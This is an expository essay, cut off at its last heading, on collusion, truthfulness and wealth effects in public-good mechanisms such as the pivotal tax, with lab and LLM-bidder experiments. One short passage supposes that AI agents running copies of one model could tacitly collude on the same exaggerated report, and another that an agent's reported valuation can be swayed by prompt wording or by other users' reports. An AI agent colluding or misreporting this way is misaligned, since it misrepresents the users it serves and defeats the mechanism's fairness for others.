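A mechanism is *coalition-proof* if no group can profit by coordinating its members' reports. *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms* (Bierbrauer and Hellwig, 2015) examines which rules for a shared project meet this standard when group members can't pay one another.

In one example, ten people consider a project that costs 4 a head. Seven value it at 3 and three value it at 10, so it is worth 51 in total and costs 40. Under a version of the pivotal tax, if everyone reports honestly, the project goes ahead and everyone pays 4, so the seven lose 1 each. If all seven report 0 instead, the total falls to 30, the project fails and nobody pays anything. The seven need no bribes to keep to this agreement, because none of them gains by breaking it. The ten people together forgo a net gain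 of 11.

Groups can also collude to reduce the tax without changing the decision. Suppose three people value the project at 0, four at 3 and three at 10. The total is 42, so the project goes ahead, but the three who value it at 10 pay 8 each instead of 4. If all ten people reported 10, everyone would pay 4 and the group would save 12.

Bierbrauer and Hellwig prove that a rule that prevents both kinds of collusion must be a vote. It can ask people whether they want the project at a fixed price and go ahead if enough of them say yes, but it can't take into account how much anyone wants it. The theorem makes these assumptions:

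- The rule is *robust*, meaning that honesty is best and collusion fails whatever people believe about one another.
- The rule treats everyone alike.
- People have quasi-linear utility and draw their values from the same finite list. Nobody is exactly indifferent at the price charged.
- Conspirators can't pay one another, and a conspiracy counts only if no member, and no smaller group within it, would gain by breaking the deal.

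The last assumption limits what conspirators can do, which makes the result more striking. If they could also pay one another, non-voting rules would still fail, and some voting rules would probably fail too.

The proof has two main steps:

1. Everyone must pay the same amount. Suppose Eli could change his report without affecting the decision or his own payment, but the change would lower Dev's payment. He and Dev could then make a deal that costs Eli nothing. A coalition-proof rule must therefore keep Dev's payment the same when Eli makes such a change. Now take any case in which the project fails, and lower people's reports to zero one at a time. None of these changes affects the decision or the payment of the person making it, so nobody's payment changes. By the end, everyone has made the same report, so a rule that treats people alike must charge them equally. They must therefore have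 been paying equal amounts from the start. When the project goes ahead, the same argument works by raising everyone's report to the maximum.
2. Only the number of supporters can matter. Suppose the rule rejects the project in one case and accepts it in another, although both have the same number of supporters. Consider a third case that combines the opponents' reports from the rejected case with the supporters' reports from the accepted one. If the rule rejects the project here, the opponents in the accepted case could have stopped it by changing their reports together. If the rule accepts it, the supporters in the rejected case could have pushed it through in the same way.

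In the ten-person example, suppose the designer knows that three people value the project at 10 and that each of the other seven values it at either 0 or 3. The project is worthwhile if at least four of the seven value it at 3. But all seven oppose it at a price of 4, so a vote doesn't reveal how many of them do. The group can lose as much as 10 if the project always goes ahead with three supporters, and can miss a gain of as much as 11 if it never does. The designer could charge everyone 1.1 when the project fails, so that people who value it at 3 would support it. The vote would then produce the right decision, but the ten people would pay a total of 11 and get nothing in return whenever the project wasn't worthwhile.

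### What the theorem means for the steward

A steward that wanted to price objections would have to make sure that objectors couldn't coordinate, or else return to counting votes. A vote would treat Dev's loss of 60 the same as Eli's loss of 10, and the steward couldn't compensate Dev because everyone would have to pay or receive the same amount. The steward's original unanimity rule is one such vote, with a threshold of 100%. Any lower threshold would also qualify, but an objector could then be outvoted.

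With more options, votes can be more complicated, but they still can't measure how strongly people feel. Bierbrauer and Hellwig explain that in some cases people can vote separately on each increase in a project's size. This resembles the median rules for choosing how much water to release, which also resist collusion when preferences are single-peaked.

The steward could escape the theorem by treating people differently, for example by returning to the fixed payments described earlier. Ana would pay 30, Ben 25 and Chloe 15, Dev would receive 70, and any of the four could refuse. A group can't gain by blocking a schedule that all its members would have accepted. If someone would have refused, a group can get the schedule through only by winning over everyone who objects, so the users outside the group must already accept it. Any collusion that benefits its members therefore leaves the other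 users no worse off. For example, if Dev's loss were 75, Ana could privately add 10 to his payment, and all four would gain. But the prospect of such an offer would bring back the holdout problem.

The steward could also give up robustness. Bierbrauer and Hellwig agree that when values are correlated, bets on other people's reports, like those that overcome the shortfall in compensation, can usually produce the best decision despite collusion. But the steward would again have to know what people believe about one another. The economists Tilman Börgers and Doug Smith have a different objection to robustness. They accept that the rules shouldn't depend on people's beliefs, but would let people's behavior under those rules depend on them. Nobody has yet worked out whether the theorem holds under this weaker requirement.

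### Collusion in the laboratory

In *The pivotal mechanism revisited*, Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2012) tested whether people would find and use these opportunities. Groups in their experiment used the pivotal mechanism to decide on a series of proposals, some of which set one subgroup against another. Everyone knew everyone else's values. The members of one subgroup could collude simply by all making the same false report. People could talk within their subgroup in one version of the experiment but not in the other.

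People who could talk to each other colluded, while those who couldn't rarely did, even though they had all the information they needed. *The Pivotal Mechanism Revisited* (Gantner, Höchtl and Sausgruber, 2011), an earlier account of the experiment, adds that experience didn't lead the silent groups to collude, while collusion in the talking groups grew stronger over time. Feri and colleagues can explain the main patterns with a model in which people make mistakes and form beliefs about how much the mistakes of people like themselves coincide.

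One simple explanation for the silent groups' behavior is that lying alone is risky. At the reservoir, Dev owes 90 if he claims a loss of 200 and Eli doesn't. Green and Laffont point out that in a large population the size of the best lie also depends on how many others are lying, which people must guess if they can't communicate. The result is discouraging for the steward because it can hardly stop neighbors from talking.

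AI agents that report on users' behalf might not need to talk to each other to collude. If Dev and Eli use copies of the same model and give them similar instructions, both copies might settle on the same exaggeration, each predicting that the other will do so. Researchers study *tacit algorithmic collusion*, in which pricing algorithms keep prices high without an explicit agreement. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva and Aswani, 2025) lists several statistical methods for detecting it.

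### Making collusion harder

One response is to use the pivotal tax only where collusion is unlikely. *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves "Pivotal Mechanism" as an Alternative to Voting for Organizational Control* proposes letting organizations choose the mechanism as a legal alternative to voting, and recommends it mainly where members' interests differ widely and the risk of collusion is small.

Large groups offer some protection. Green and Laffont considered $n$ conspirators in a population of $N$ who don't know what the others will report. A bigger lie is more likely to change the decision, but it also exposes them to a bigger tax if they have misjudged the others. In a large population, the best plan is for each conspirator to claim the group's entire combined value, so Dev and Eli would each claim a loss of 70. If the others' reports vary around a total of zero, each conspirator's expected gain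 is at most of the order of

$$\frac{nV^2}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $V$ is the conspirators' combined value. The gain shrinks as the population grows because a given lie becomes less likely to decide the outcome.

A larger population also contains more possible conspiracies, including some among people with unusually strong feelings. Green and Laffont prove that the chance that any conspiracy offers its members more than a small gain still approaches zero as the population grows, as long as it has fewer members than roughly the sixth root of the population, which is only 10 for a million people. For larger conspiracies, they argue informally that members would be tempted to leave the effort to others, agreements would be expensive to enforce, and the wild exaggeration would be easy to notice. Neither the proof nor the informal arguments help when there are only five users.

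Green and Laffont had also suggested asking only a random sample of people. If the steward secretly consulted three of the five users, Dev and Eli would both be in the sample only 30% of the time. If only one of them were sampled, he could owe a large tax for his lie. But Dev would have a 40% chance of having no say.

Keeping reports secret is of limited use against collusion. A secret ballot in a large election prevents vote buyers from checking whether they got what they paid for, but at the reservoir, Dev can tell from his own bill what Eli reported. Dev's bill is zero if Eli kept his promise and 90 if Eli was honest. Secrecy also doesn't stop one person from using two names.

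Safronov's *Coalition-proof full efficient implementation* instead changes the payments, so that each pair of people compensate each other for the effects of their reports on one another. Under certain conditions, this guarantees anyone who reports honestly the average welfare they could have expected from efficient decisions before anyone's values were known, whatever the others report. If Ana, Ben and Chloe are honest, their welfare is secure, and Dev and Eli together receive the rest of the group's total. Dev and Eli therefore want that total to be as large as possible and gain nothing by jointly blocking a worthwhile schedule.

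Safronov's guarantee concerns averages, so it doesn't contradict Bierbrauer and Hellwig's theorem. To calculate those averages, the steward has to know how likely different values are. The scheme also doesn't restore Dev's veto. It is efficient and uses no outside money, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem generally rules out voluntary participation in such schemes.

### Identifying the colluders

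Green and Laffont note that if the steward knows who is colluding, it can treat the conspirators as one person. Dev and Eli would then submit a joint report and owe 100 for blocking the schedule. That is more than the 70 they would lose from the schedule, so they would do best to report honestly.

However, a steward who mistook honest objectors for conspirators would overcharge them. Suppose Dev and Eli would each lose 60 and have made no agreement with each other. Their honest reports block the schedule, and they owe 40 each, or 80 in total. If the steward treats them as conspirators, they owe 100 together and have to agree on how to divide it.

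Kudva and Aswani use a detection algorithm for auctions of identical items in which each bidder wants only one. Suppose three items are for sale and five bidders value an item at 1, 70, 101, 102 and 103. If they bid honestly, the top three win and pay 70 each. But if the bidders at 101 and 103 collude, the one at 101 can bid 0. The price then falls to 1, and the pair's combined gain rises from 64 to 102, which they can share. The bidder at 70 wins the third item instead, so the items' total value to the winners falls from 306 to 275.

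Kudva and Aswani propose that the auctioneer run a VCG auction for the bidders that an algorithm considers honest, and offer the suspected colluders the remaining items at a fixed price. The suspects can't change that price by coordinating, so they have no reason to lie. Kudva and Aswani cite an earlier proof that without information about who may be colluding, a truthful auction that fully resists collusion has to offer everyone fixed prices. In their simulations, this method produced more value and more revenue than running VCG for the honest bidders alone.

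The method doesn't transfer easily to the reservoir, because an auctioneer can divide the items between two groups of bidders, but the steward can't divide a schedule that applies to everyone. Collusion also harms different people in the two settings. Kudva and Aswani prove that colluding bidders in their auctions never hurt the honest ones, because they collude to lower the price, and only the seller loses. At the reservoir, Ana, Ben and Chloe lose gains of 100 when Dev and Eli collude.

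Relying on detection would also undermine the third premise of the case for payment rules, that the steward needs no verdict on anyone's sincerity, because the steward would have to judge whether Dev and Eli had made a deal. That question is easier to answer than whether each of them is sincere, since a deal may leave messages or payments behind. But Kudva and Aswani note that detection algorithms' output isn't enough for a legal finding of collusion, which requires evidence that the parties communicated. Similar reports from Dev and Eli wouldn't prove much, because a schedule that dries out Dev's fields may well dry out Eli's too.

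## Whether people and AI agents report truthfully in practice

Even when nobody colludes, a strategy-proof rule produces honest reports only if people can tell that lying won't help them. Under the pivotal tax, Dev may still exaggerate, assuming that a bigger claim gets a better result, as in ordinary bargaining. The steward would then be working with false figures.

### The pivotal tax in the laboratory

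Economists can measure honesty in a laboratory because they decide what a project is worth to each participant and pay them accordingly. Homma, Shen and colleagues (2018) describe two early tests in *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*. In 2000, Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac explained the pivotal tax to groups of five or ten people who knew only their own values, and fewer than 10% of the reports were truthful. In 2001, Kawagoe and Mori found that 16% of reports were truthful when participants had only an explanation of the rule. With tables that showed what they would earn from each combination of reports, which made the incentives easier to see without changing them, 47% were truthful.

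Homma and colleagues went further and gave participants only tables. Forty students in Tokyo used the pivotal tax in pairs, changing partners over 20 rounds. A project cost 20 and was worth 9 to one player and 13 to the other. They would split the cost equally, so the first player would lose 1 and the second would gain 3. The first player was in Dev's position on a small scale. Because reports had to be whole numbers, each player had two equally good choices: 8 or 9 for the first player, and 12 or 13 for the second. First players made one of their best choices 74% of the time, second players 82%, and both players in a pair 61%.

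In *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*, the published version of the study, other pairs received an explanation of the rule instead of the tables and did about as well. Of the 20 first players who received the explanation, 12 mostly made one of their best choices, compared with 11 of those who had tables. Among second players, 15 did so with the explanation and 14 with the tables. An explanation may therefore be enough when only two people take part and they have time to practice.

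### Lies that cost nothing

Kawagoe and Mori attributed the low rates of honesty to truth being only *weakly* best under the pivotal tax. No other report ever does better, but many do equally well. For example, Dev's exaggerated claim of 90 costs him nothing as long as the others report gains of 100, so he could repeat it every year without seeing any sign of a mistake.

*適合的学習過程の下でのピボタル・メカニズムの真実表明誘発性能* (Soyama and Mori, 2009) tested this diagnosis by comparing the ordinary yes-or-no tax with a graded version, in which the reports determine the size of a project. Each participant had a true value of 70 and could report 50, 70 or 90. Their partner was a computer that picked one of the same three numbers at random. The table shows the points a participant earned in one setting of each version.

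| Participant's report | Yes-or-no project: computer reports 50 / 70 / 90 | Graded project: computer reports 50 / 70 / 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 / −9 / 9 | 0 / 200 / 0 |
| 70 (true) | 0 / 9 / 9 | 200 / 400 / 200 |
| 90 | −2 / 9 / 9 | 0 / 200 / 0 |

In the yes-or-no version, each lie loses the participant points against only one of the computer's three reports. In the graded version, every lie always loses the participant 200 points, because any false report makes the project a little too large or too small for them.

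In the first nine rounds, people were about equally honest in both versions, at 49% for the yes-or-no project and 46% for the graded one. Choosing at random would give 33%. In the last nine rounds, the figures were 58% and 86%. Participants in the graded version had evidently learned by trial and error, since they had shown no better grasp of the rule at the start. Reporting 50 in the yes-or-no version was harder to unlearn because it usually cost nothing, even though it cost more on average. At the exchange rates used, it cost 1,440 yen in a third of the rounds, while a lie in the graded version usually cost 160 yen each time.

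Mori and Soyama found another source of error in an earlier experiment, where a number of participants calculated their earnings as though the tax didn't exist. If someone making this mistake values a project at 70 and owes 61 toward its cost, they will report 90 to make sure it goes ahead. Even a strict penalty for lying doesn't always make people report truthfully. When Kawagoe and Mori tried the graded version in 1999 with five people and ten possible reports, only 20% of reports over ten rounds were truthful.

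Weak incentives can also let a whole group settle on a bad decision. Suppose Ben reports −100 and Dev −200, while Ana and Chloe are honest. The old schedule continues, and nobody is pivotal or pays anything. Ben would gain 30 from the new schedule, but given Dev's report, he would have to pay 130 to get it. Nobody can do better by changing only their own report, so these reports form a *Nash equilibrium*, and Ben has no reason to correct his insincere objection, even with experience.

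A mechanism is *secure* if it is strategy-proof and every Nash equilibrium leads to the intended outcome. In *Secure Implementation Experiments*, Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2006) compared a secure Groves mechanism with the pivotal tax, which has many equilibria. Participants chose their best strategies significantly more often under the secure mechanism.

The steward can't get this benefit while it asks for a yes-or-no decision. Payments can't vary among reports that lead to the same decision, so most lies must go unpenalized when only two decisions are possible. The steward could get closer by asking users how much they value each amount of water it might release, because then even a small lie could change the amount released. But users would have to describe their preferences in much more detail.

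### How much the errors matter

The new schedule's total gain is 40, so a single error smaller than that would not change the outcome. In Homma and colleagues' experiment, the project was worth building, and at least 93% of pairs using the pivotal tax built it, although both players chose a best report in only 61% of pairs.

Misreports did more harm under the tax itself. First players most often reported 8, in 56% of choices, instead of their true value of 9. In the reservoir example, this would be an exaggerated objection, claiming a loss of 2 instead of 1. It cost the first player nothing but raised the second player's tax from 1 to 2. In 186 of the 400 pairings, the first player reported 8 and the second reported 12 or 13, so the project went ahead but the tax consumed its entire gain of 2. The tables also showed the partner's earnings, so some first players may have raised their partner's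 tax knowingly. Another 18% of choices were 10, a generous report that spared the partner any tax.

Another 40 students decided on the same project through voluntary contributions. Each offered an amount, and the project went ahead if the offers covered its cost. Otherwise, they kept their money. In 78% of pairs the offers were 8 and 12, which left each player 1 ahead. Pairs using voluntary contributions built the project 79% of the time, less often than pairs using the pivotal tax, but they kept more of the gain and rarely left anyone worse off. When participants received explanations instead of tables, the two mechanisms no longer differed significantly in how often they led to the right decision.

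In the reservoir example, the equivalent would be for Ana, Ben and Chloe to pledge money toward an offer to Dev, who could refuse it. The comparison probably overstates how well this approach works, because the students knew each other's values and could easily find an even split. In larger groups studied by Marks and Croson in 1999, voluntary contributions led to the right decision only about half the time, whether or not people knew each other's values. In 2006, Healy compared five mechanisms in groups of five who knew only their own preferences, and found that the Groves mechanism with pivotal taxes was the most efficient. However, those groups were choosing a quantity, so lying was more likely to lower the liar's payoff.

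### Rules whose safety is easy to see

In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard called *obvious strategy-proofness*. A mechanism meets it if, whenever a person could depart from honest play, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing. People can then see that honesty is safe without working through what everyone else might do.

A sealed-bid second-price auction fails this test. A bidder who values an item at 30 and bids 30 might win nothing, while a bid of 40 might win the item for 10. To see that 30 is still the best bid, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible set of opposing bids. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. At a price of 20, a bidder who plans to leave at 30 can't lose money by staying in and would gain nothing by leaving now. Shah, Zhu and colleagues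 (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, estimated from published experiments that people's bids missed their true values by about 9.3% on average in the sealed auction. In the clock auction, the figure was 3.5% if bidders could see others leave and 5.8% if they couldn't.

The formal property may not fully explain why people bid more truthfully in clock auctions. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, cite a later experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch that tested the clock auction's features separately. Seeing the clock and learning when others left both improved bidding, but bidding step by step had no significant further effect. People even bid more truthfully in a sealed auction when the instructions described it as a clock.

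The steward's original unanimity rule is obviously strategy-proof. Dev is certain to end at 0 if he objects, and he can't do better by accepting. If Ana accepts, the worst she can get is the status quo, which is also the best she could get by objecting. Fixed payments are obviously strategy-proof for the same reason. Once the steward has offered Dev 70 for his loss of 60, accepting can't leave him below 0 and refusing can't leave him above it. Majority voting between two options is strategy-proof, but not obviously strategy-proof. Dev might vote no and lose 60 because the others outvote him, or vote yes and lose nothing because the others reject the schedule.

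The pivotal tax fails too, and asking the questions in a different order can't fix it. The problem arises with the first person whose answer could matter, if the others' values might outweigh theirs in either direction. If that person is Dev, an honest answer could lead to the new schedule and a loss of 60, while a lie could keep the old schedule with no tax. If it is Ana, an honest answer could leave her with the old schedule, while a lie could gain her the full 50. Either of them would have to compare the answers case by case, as in the sealed auction.

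The steward can make the choice obvious for whoever reports last. If that is Dev, it can add up the others' reports and then ask him whether he would pay 100 to keep the old schedule. But only one person can report last, so if the steward wants everyone to see that honesty is safe, it has to give up the efficiency of the pivotal tax and return to a veto, with or without fixed payments.

### Language models as bidders

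People may not need to work out a rule themselves if AI agents report for them. An agent could check every case before it reports Dev's loss. Researchers have not tested language models on a yes-or-no decision with objections like the steward's, but several experiments have tested them in second-price auctions, where the payment rule is the pivotal tax applied to a single item.

Zhu and colleagues ran auctions with three bidders, each of whom had a random value between $0 and $49. For their main tests, they chose four models from 2024 and early 2025 because these models still made enough errors to study. The table shows how far the average bid was from the bidder's value.

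| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

The models usually bid too little, whereas people tend to bid too much. This may be because the models' most common written plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit, which makes sense when winners pay their own bids but not when they pay the second-highest bid. The payment rule seemed to make little difference to GPT-4o, which bid between 82% and 88% of its value whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

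Better instructions helped even without a clock. When Zhu and colleagues added a short description of what happens if the bidder wins or loses, the average size of the error in the sealed auction fell from $3.20 to $1.29. A reminder that the bid decides *whether* the bidder wins, not *what* it pays, reduced the error to $1.95. Both effects become marginal after a correction for the twenty prompts in the study. Asking models to predict what the other bidders would do raised the error from $3.16 to $3.93. In a separate school-ranking task, explaining that a rejection doesn't hurt an applicant's later chances cut models' ranking errors from 4.2% to 0.2%.

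A steward could add a similar reminder to its pivotal tax, saying that a report can determine whether the user changes the outcome, but not how much changing it would cost. It shouldn't rely on an agent's explanation to check that the reminder worked. After Zhu and colleagues gave the bidding reminder, bids improved, but none of the 600 plans they collected repeated its point.

In the ordinary auction, bids from four newer models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) differed from their values by an average of only 3 cents. An unfamiliar description could still mislead some of them. When the instructions called the highest competing bid the "price to win", Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to about $8.70. Many of its plans correctly derived the best bid, but for an auction in which winners pay what they bid. The two GPT-5 models did not make this mistake.

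Shah and colleagues also found large differences between models. In a sealed second-price auction, GPT-5-mini's average error was 0.2% of the average value, compared with 5.6% for people, 8.7% for GPT-4o and 55% for the small model Llama-3-8B. In the clock auctions, though, GPT-5-mini recorded no bids because it stated the right strategy at once and never completed the step-by-step procedure. An interface that makes a rule easier for people may hinder an agent that already understands the rule.

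With AI models, as with people, untruthful reports can still lead to good decisions. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 auctions with each of two small models. The three bidders had values such as 40, 65 and 90. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly truthful every time, while Llama 3.1 8B's was truthful only once and ranged from 75 to 100. The item still went to the bidder who valued it most in all 60 auctions, because a bid of 75 is enough to beat a rival who values the item at 65. Llama 4 Scout at first seemed less honest than it was, because the software that collected its bids sometimes read the wrong number from its answer. A steward that takes reports from AI agents could misread them in the same way.

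Errors in the same direction are more worrying because they accumulate. Suppose all four users rely on agents that misreport by as much as GPT-4o did in its bids, understating each gain by 12% and overstating Dev's loss by 12%. The reported total falls from 40 to about 21, which is still positive, so the schedule goes ahead. But the total tax rises from 10 to about 29, because Ana now pays 23 and Ben pays 6. A schedule with a small enough total gain would be rejected.

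### When the prompt changes the preference

In all these auctions, the experimenters gave the agent its value as a number. Dev's agent would have to work out his loss from what he told it, and his wording might affect the result. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Dongxin Guo (2026) argues that standard truthful auctions, including VCG, fail for language-model agents whose valuations depend on the prompt, and proposes using obviously strategy-proof mechanisms instead.

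Agents whose valuations depend on the wording of a prompt do not always profit from lying. The proof for the pivotal tax shows that, whatever value an agent has, no other report serves that value better. If one prompt leads Dev's agent to put his loss at 60 and another leads it to say 110, the proof covers both cases. But the agent may no longer be serving Dev. If his real loss is 60, a report of 110 makes him pay 100 to avoid it. Anyone who can influence the wording of the prompt can also influence the decision.

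The incentive to be honest disappears if one person's report can change another agent's valuation. Suppose Dev's agent reads Ana's report before submitting its own. Ana claims a gain of 200, and the agent lowers Dev's loss from 60 to 40 because she seems to need the water so much. Without Ana, the others' reports now total +10, so she is no longer pivotal and avoids her tax of 10. The proof assumed that she couldn't affect the others' reports. The steward can restore that condition by collecting all the reports before any agent sees another's, and by describing the schedule to every agent in words that no user can change.

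An obviously strategy-proof rule doesn't stop an agent's valuation from changing with the prompt. With a fixed offer of 70, Dev's agent only has to judge whether his loss is above or below that amount, which is easier than estimating it exactly. But if the agent puts the loss at 60 under one prompt and 110 under another, it will accept the offer under the first and refuse it under the second. Wording affected play even in Zhu and colleagues' clock auctions, where the agents knew their exact values. Claude Sonnet 5's average error was $0.49 with one description of how the bidders' values arose and $2.12 with another.

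The bidding experiments can't show how often an agent would misjudge its user's value, because the agents were told that value. A more relevant test would give an agent several descriptions of the same farm, with the same facts in each, and compare the losses it reports.

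## Objections that payments misjudge: unequal wealth, principle and malice

A truthful report shows the steward how much money a person would trade for a change. That amount can still be a poor guide to how badly the change would hurt them, or to whether the steward should count their objection at all.

### A grave harm and a small bid

Suppose Dev is poor, with savings of 30, and the new schedule would dry up the well his family drinks from. He wouldn't accept that for less than 300. Under the pivotal tax, keeping the old schedule would cost him 100, the amount the others would gain from the new one. He can't pay more than 30, so he reports a loss of 30. The total is still positive, at 70, so the steward adopts the new schedule.

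The next year, the steward proposes a pump that would restore the well. It is worth 20 each to Ben and Chloe. Dev can still offer only 30. Ana, who is rich, would find the noise irritating and would pay 100 to avoid it. The values add up to −30, so the steward drops the plan, and Ana pays a tax of 70 that she hardly notices.

What people will pay depends on what they own, which economists call a *wealth effect*. Quasi-linear utility rules out this effect, so it implies that the least Dev would accept to bear a loss equals the most he would pay to prevent it. But Dev would accept no less than 300 and pay no more than 30. If he reports 300, he blocks the schedule and owes 70 more than he has. Groves and Ledyard, in *Some Limitations of Demand Revealing Processes* (1977), warned that mechanisms of this kind can drive some people into bankruptcy. Tideman and Tullock replied that none of the problems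 Groves and Ledyard listed made the process unacceptable.

With only two options, each user's best report is still always the most they would pay to change the outcome. But for Dev, that amount measures his savings instead of his loss.

With three or more options, a voter may have no report that is always best. Tideman and Tullock give the example of a voter who would pay 22 for B over C and 32 for A over B, but only 50 for A over C. Suppose this voter lists A at 50, B at 22 and C at 0. If the others value B at 30 and the rest at nothing, B wins by 52 to 50, although the voter would have paid the 30 needed to switch to A. Listing A at 54 would have achieved the switch. But if the others value only C, at 52, listing A at 54 makes A win, and the voter pays 52 for a change worth 50. Lowering B to 18 instead would fix both cases, but B would then lose to C in some cases where the voter wants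 B to win. The best list depends on which option would win without the voter, so the voter has to guess how others will report.

Baisa (2015), in *Overbidding and Inefficiencies in Multi-unit Vickrey Auctions for Normal Goods*, found a similar problem in auctions of several identical items. When bidders are willing to pay more as they get richer, truthful bidding is no longer always best. They bid honestly for the first item but tend to overstate what later items are worth to them, because someone who gets the first item cheaply has more left to spend on the next.

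### Adjusting for wealth

Defenders of the pivotal tax can reply that it was not meant to cure poverty. Tideman and Tullock claimed good results only for a given distribution of wealth. On this view, if Dev has too little money, the government should give him more, and he can then decide whether to spend it on his well. That is reasonable where a government does redistribute wealth, but the steward has to decide about the schedule now, while Dev has 30.

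The steward could instead give poorer users' reports more weight. Roberts's theorem allows this, provided that the weights don't depend on the reports. If person $i$ has weight $\lambda_i$, the price of blocking a schedule that the others want becomes

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\sum_{j \neq i} \lambda_j r_j .$$

With a weight of 4 for Dev and 1 for everyone else, his 30 counts as 120. The weighted total is −20, so he keeps his well and pays 100/4 = 25, which he can afford.

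The steward would have to know how rich people are. Wealth is easier to check than the value of a well, but users could hide assets or put land in a poor relative's name. Weights can also make it cheaper to pay someone else to object. Suppose Ana wants to stop a plan worth 50 each to Ben and Chloe. Blocking it herself would cost 100. Dev, who has a weight of 4 and doesn't mind the plan, could block it for 25, so Ana could pay him 30 to object for her. His weight also multiplies all his other reports, including those about minor annoyances.

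The steward could instead give every user the same 100 tokens each year, to be spent only on its decisions. Ana's wealth would then give her no advantage, unless she bought other people's tokens. But the proof that telling the truth is the best strategy assumes that a unit of payment is always worth the same to the person paying it, and a token's value depends on what the steward proposes next. Unused tokens expire at the end of the year, so on the last day Ana would spend all of hers to avoid a little noise. Dev might have used up his tokens before the steward proposed drying up his well. Paying in hours of work on the dam would avoid the expiry problem, but someone with two jobs has fewer hours to spare.

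The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1982), measured the strength of desires by the risks people take to satisfy them. Someone who risks their life to escape a government that has barred them from higher education evidently cares a great deal about education, whether rich or poor. This is good evidence when the person has really taken the risk. But the steward would have only Dev's word about what he would risk for his well, and Dev could exaggerate that as easily as his loss.

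A veto with a fixed offer protects Dev better. If the steward offers him 70, he can refuse without needing any money. Poverty still affects his choice, since he might need medicine and so accept 70 for a loss that a richer person would not. But he would judge himself better off than under the status quo.

### Objectors who name no price

Now suppose Dev has money, but the new schedule would flood a spring that is sacred to his family. He says no payment could make up for it. He could best express this by reporting an infinite loss.

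If Dev reports an infinite loss under the pivotal tax, the reported total becomes minus infinity, and the old schedule continues however much the others would gain. Dev pays 100, the same as if he had claimed a loss of 101. The steward doesn't need to decide whether Dev really has no price, because Dev would pay the same amount if he were pretending.

The arithmetic fails when there is more than one such objector. If Eli also reports an infinite loss, neither man is pivotal, since the other's report would have stopped the schedule anyway. They block it without paying anything, and without having colluded. If Ana believes that she has an absolute duty to irrigate and reports an infinite gain, the total is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The subsidized Groves payments fail even if only Ana reports an infinite value, because the sponsor then owes each of the others an infinite sum.

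The steward could cap reports at 200. Dev would then report 200 and keep the spring if the others reported gains of less than that. He would lose it if they reported 250, so whoever set the cap would have set a price on the spring, which Dev had refused to do.

Refusing to sell at any price is also different from being willing to pay any price. If Dev has only 30, an honest report of infinity bankrupts him. Or he may think paying for the spring is as wrong as selling it. If he therefore reports nothing, the steward treats him as indifferent and floods the spring.

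Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca introduced the term *protected values* in 1997, and psychologists use it for values that people refuse to trade for anything else. Such refusals are common in disputes over nuclear power. In an online survey across Italy, most respondents opposed new nuclear plants, and some wouldn't accept them for any compensation.

People may hold these values less absolutely than they say. Baron and Sarah Leshner reported in 2000 that people were less likely to call a value absolute after thinking of counterexamples, and were more willing to compromise when the harm was small and unlikely. If Dev would accept a one-in-a-million chance of flooding the spring in return for 1 unit of money, an economist might infer that his price for flooding it is about one million, which is very high but which a Groves mechanism can handle. Dev could reasonably reject the inference, because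 accepting a tiny risk of an accidental flood doesn't commit him to agreeing to a deliberate one.

### When an offer of money reduces support

Offering compensation can create objections. In 1997, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee published two surveys that asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), 50.8% of 305 residents were willing when the question didn't mention money, but 24.6% were when it included compensation. In the other survey, of 206 residents, support fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The size of the offer made no difference.

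The usual explanation is *crowding out*, in which people who would have accepted the site as a civic duty start to treat it as a deal and find the deal unattractive. People might also take the offer as a sign that the site is more dangerous than they had thought. In either case, the payment changes how people value the site. Quasi-linear utility doesn't allow for this, since it assumes that people always prefer more money if the plan stays the same.

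The effect would be especially damaging when each person has a veto. If four people each accepted independently with a probability of 50.8%, all four would accept 6.7% of the time. At 24.6%, all four would accept only 0.4% of the time. A steward that offered everyone money as a precaution could lose some of the few agreements it would otherwise have had.

Later research is more favorable to compensation. *Nuclear waste in my backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized experiment in which people chose between hypothetical policies. Support for nuclear power fell when it came with a waste site nearby, which suggests that some people wanted the benefits but expected others to live near the waste. Economic incentives reduced this free-riding. In another version of the paper, Bonev and colleagues conclude that payments combined with a local referendum could overcome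 opposition to a site. Letting residents decide together whether to accept a payment may make it seem less like a bribe. However, it also lets a majority override someone in Dev's position.

Swiss opinion has changed too. gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* (2024) reports that most people, both nationally and in the affected region, were willing to have the waste site in their own area. The national figure was 66%, according to Nagra's *What does Switzerland think about the deep geological repository?* Nagra, which is responsible for disposing of the waste, commissioned the survey. The results don't show how an offer of money would affect acceptance.

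The steward could avoid putting a price on anything by drawing lots to decide whose land bears the harm. Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey (1997), in *Fairness and competence in democratic decisions*, found that people don't always accept lotteries or prices as ways to choose a nuclear waste site. People accepted lotteries only when all the candidate sites were efficient choices. A lottery might settle a dispute about fairness between Dev and Eli, but it wouldn't satisfy Dev if he thinks nobody should flood the spring.

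### Honest spite

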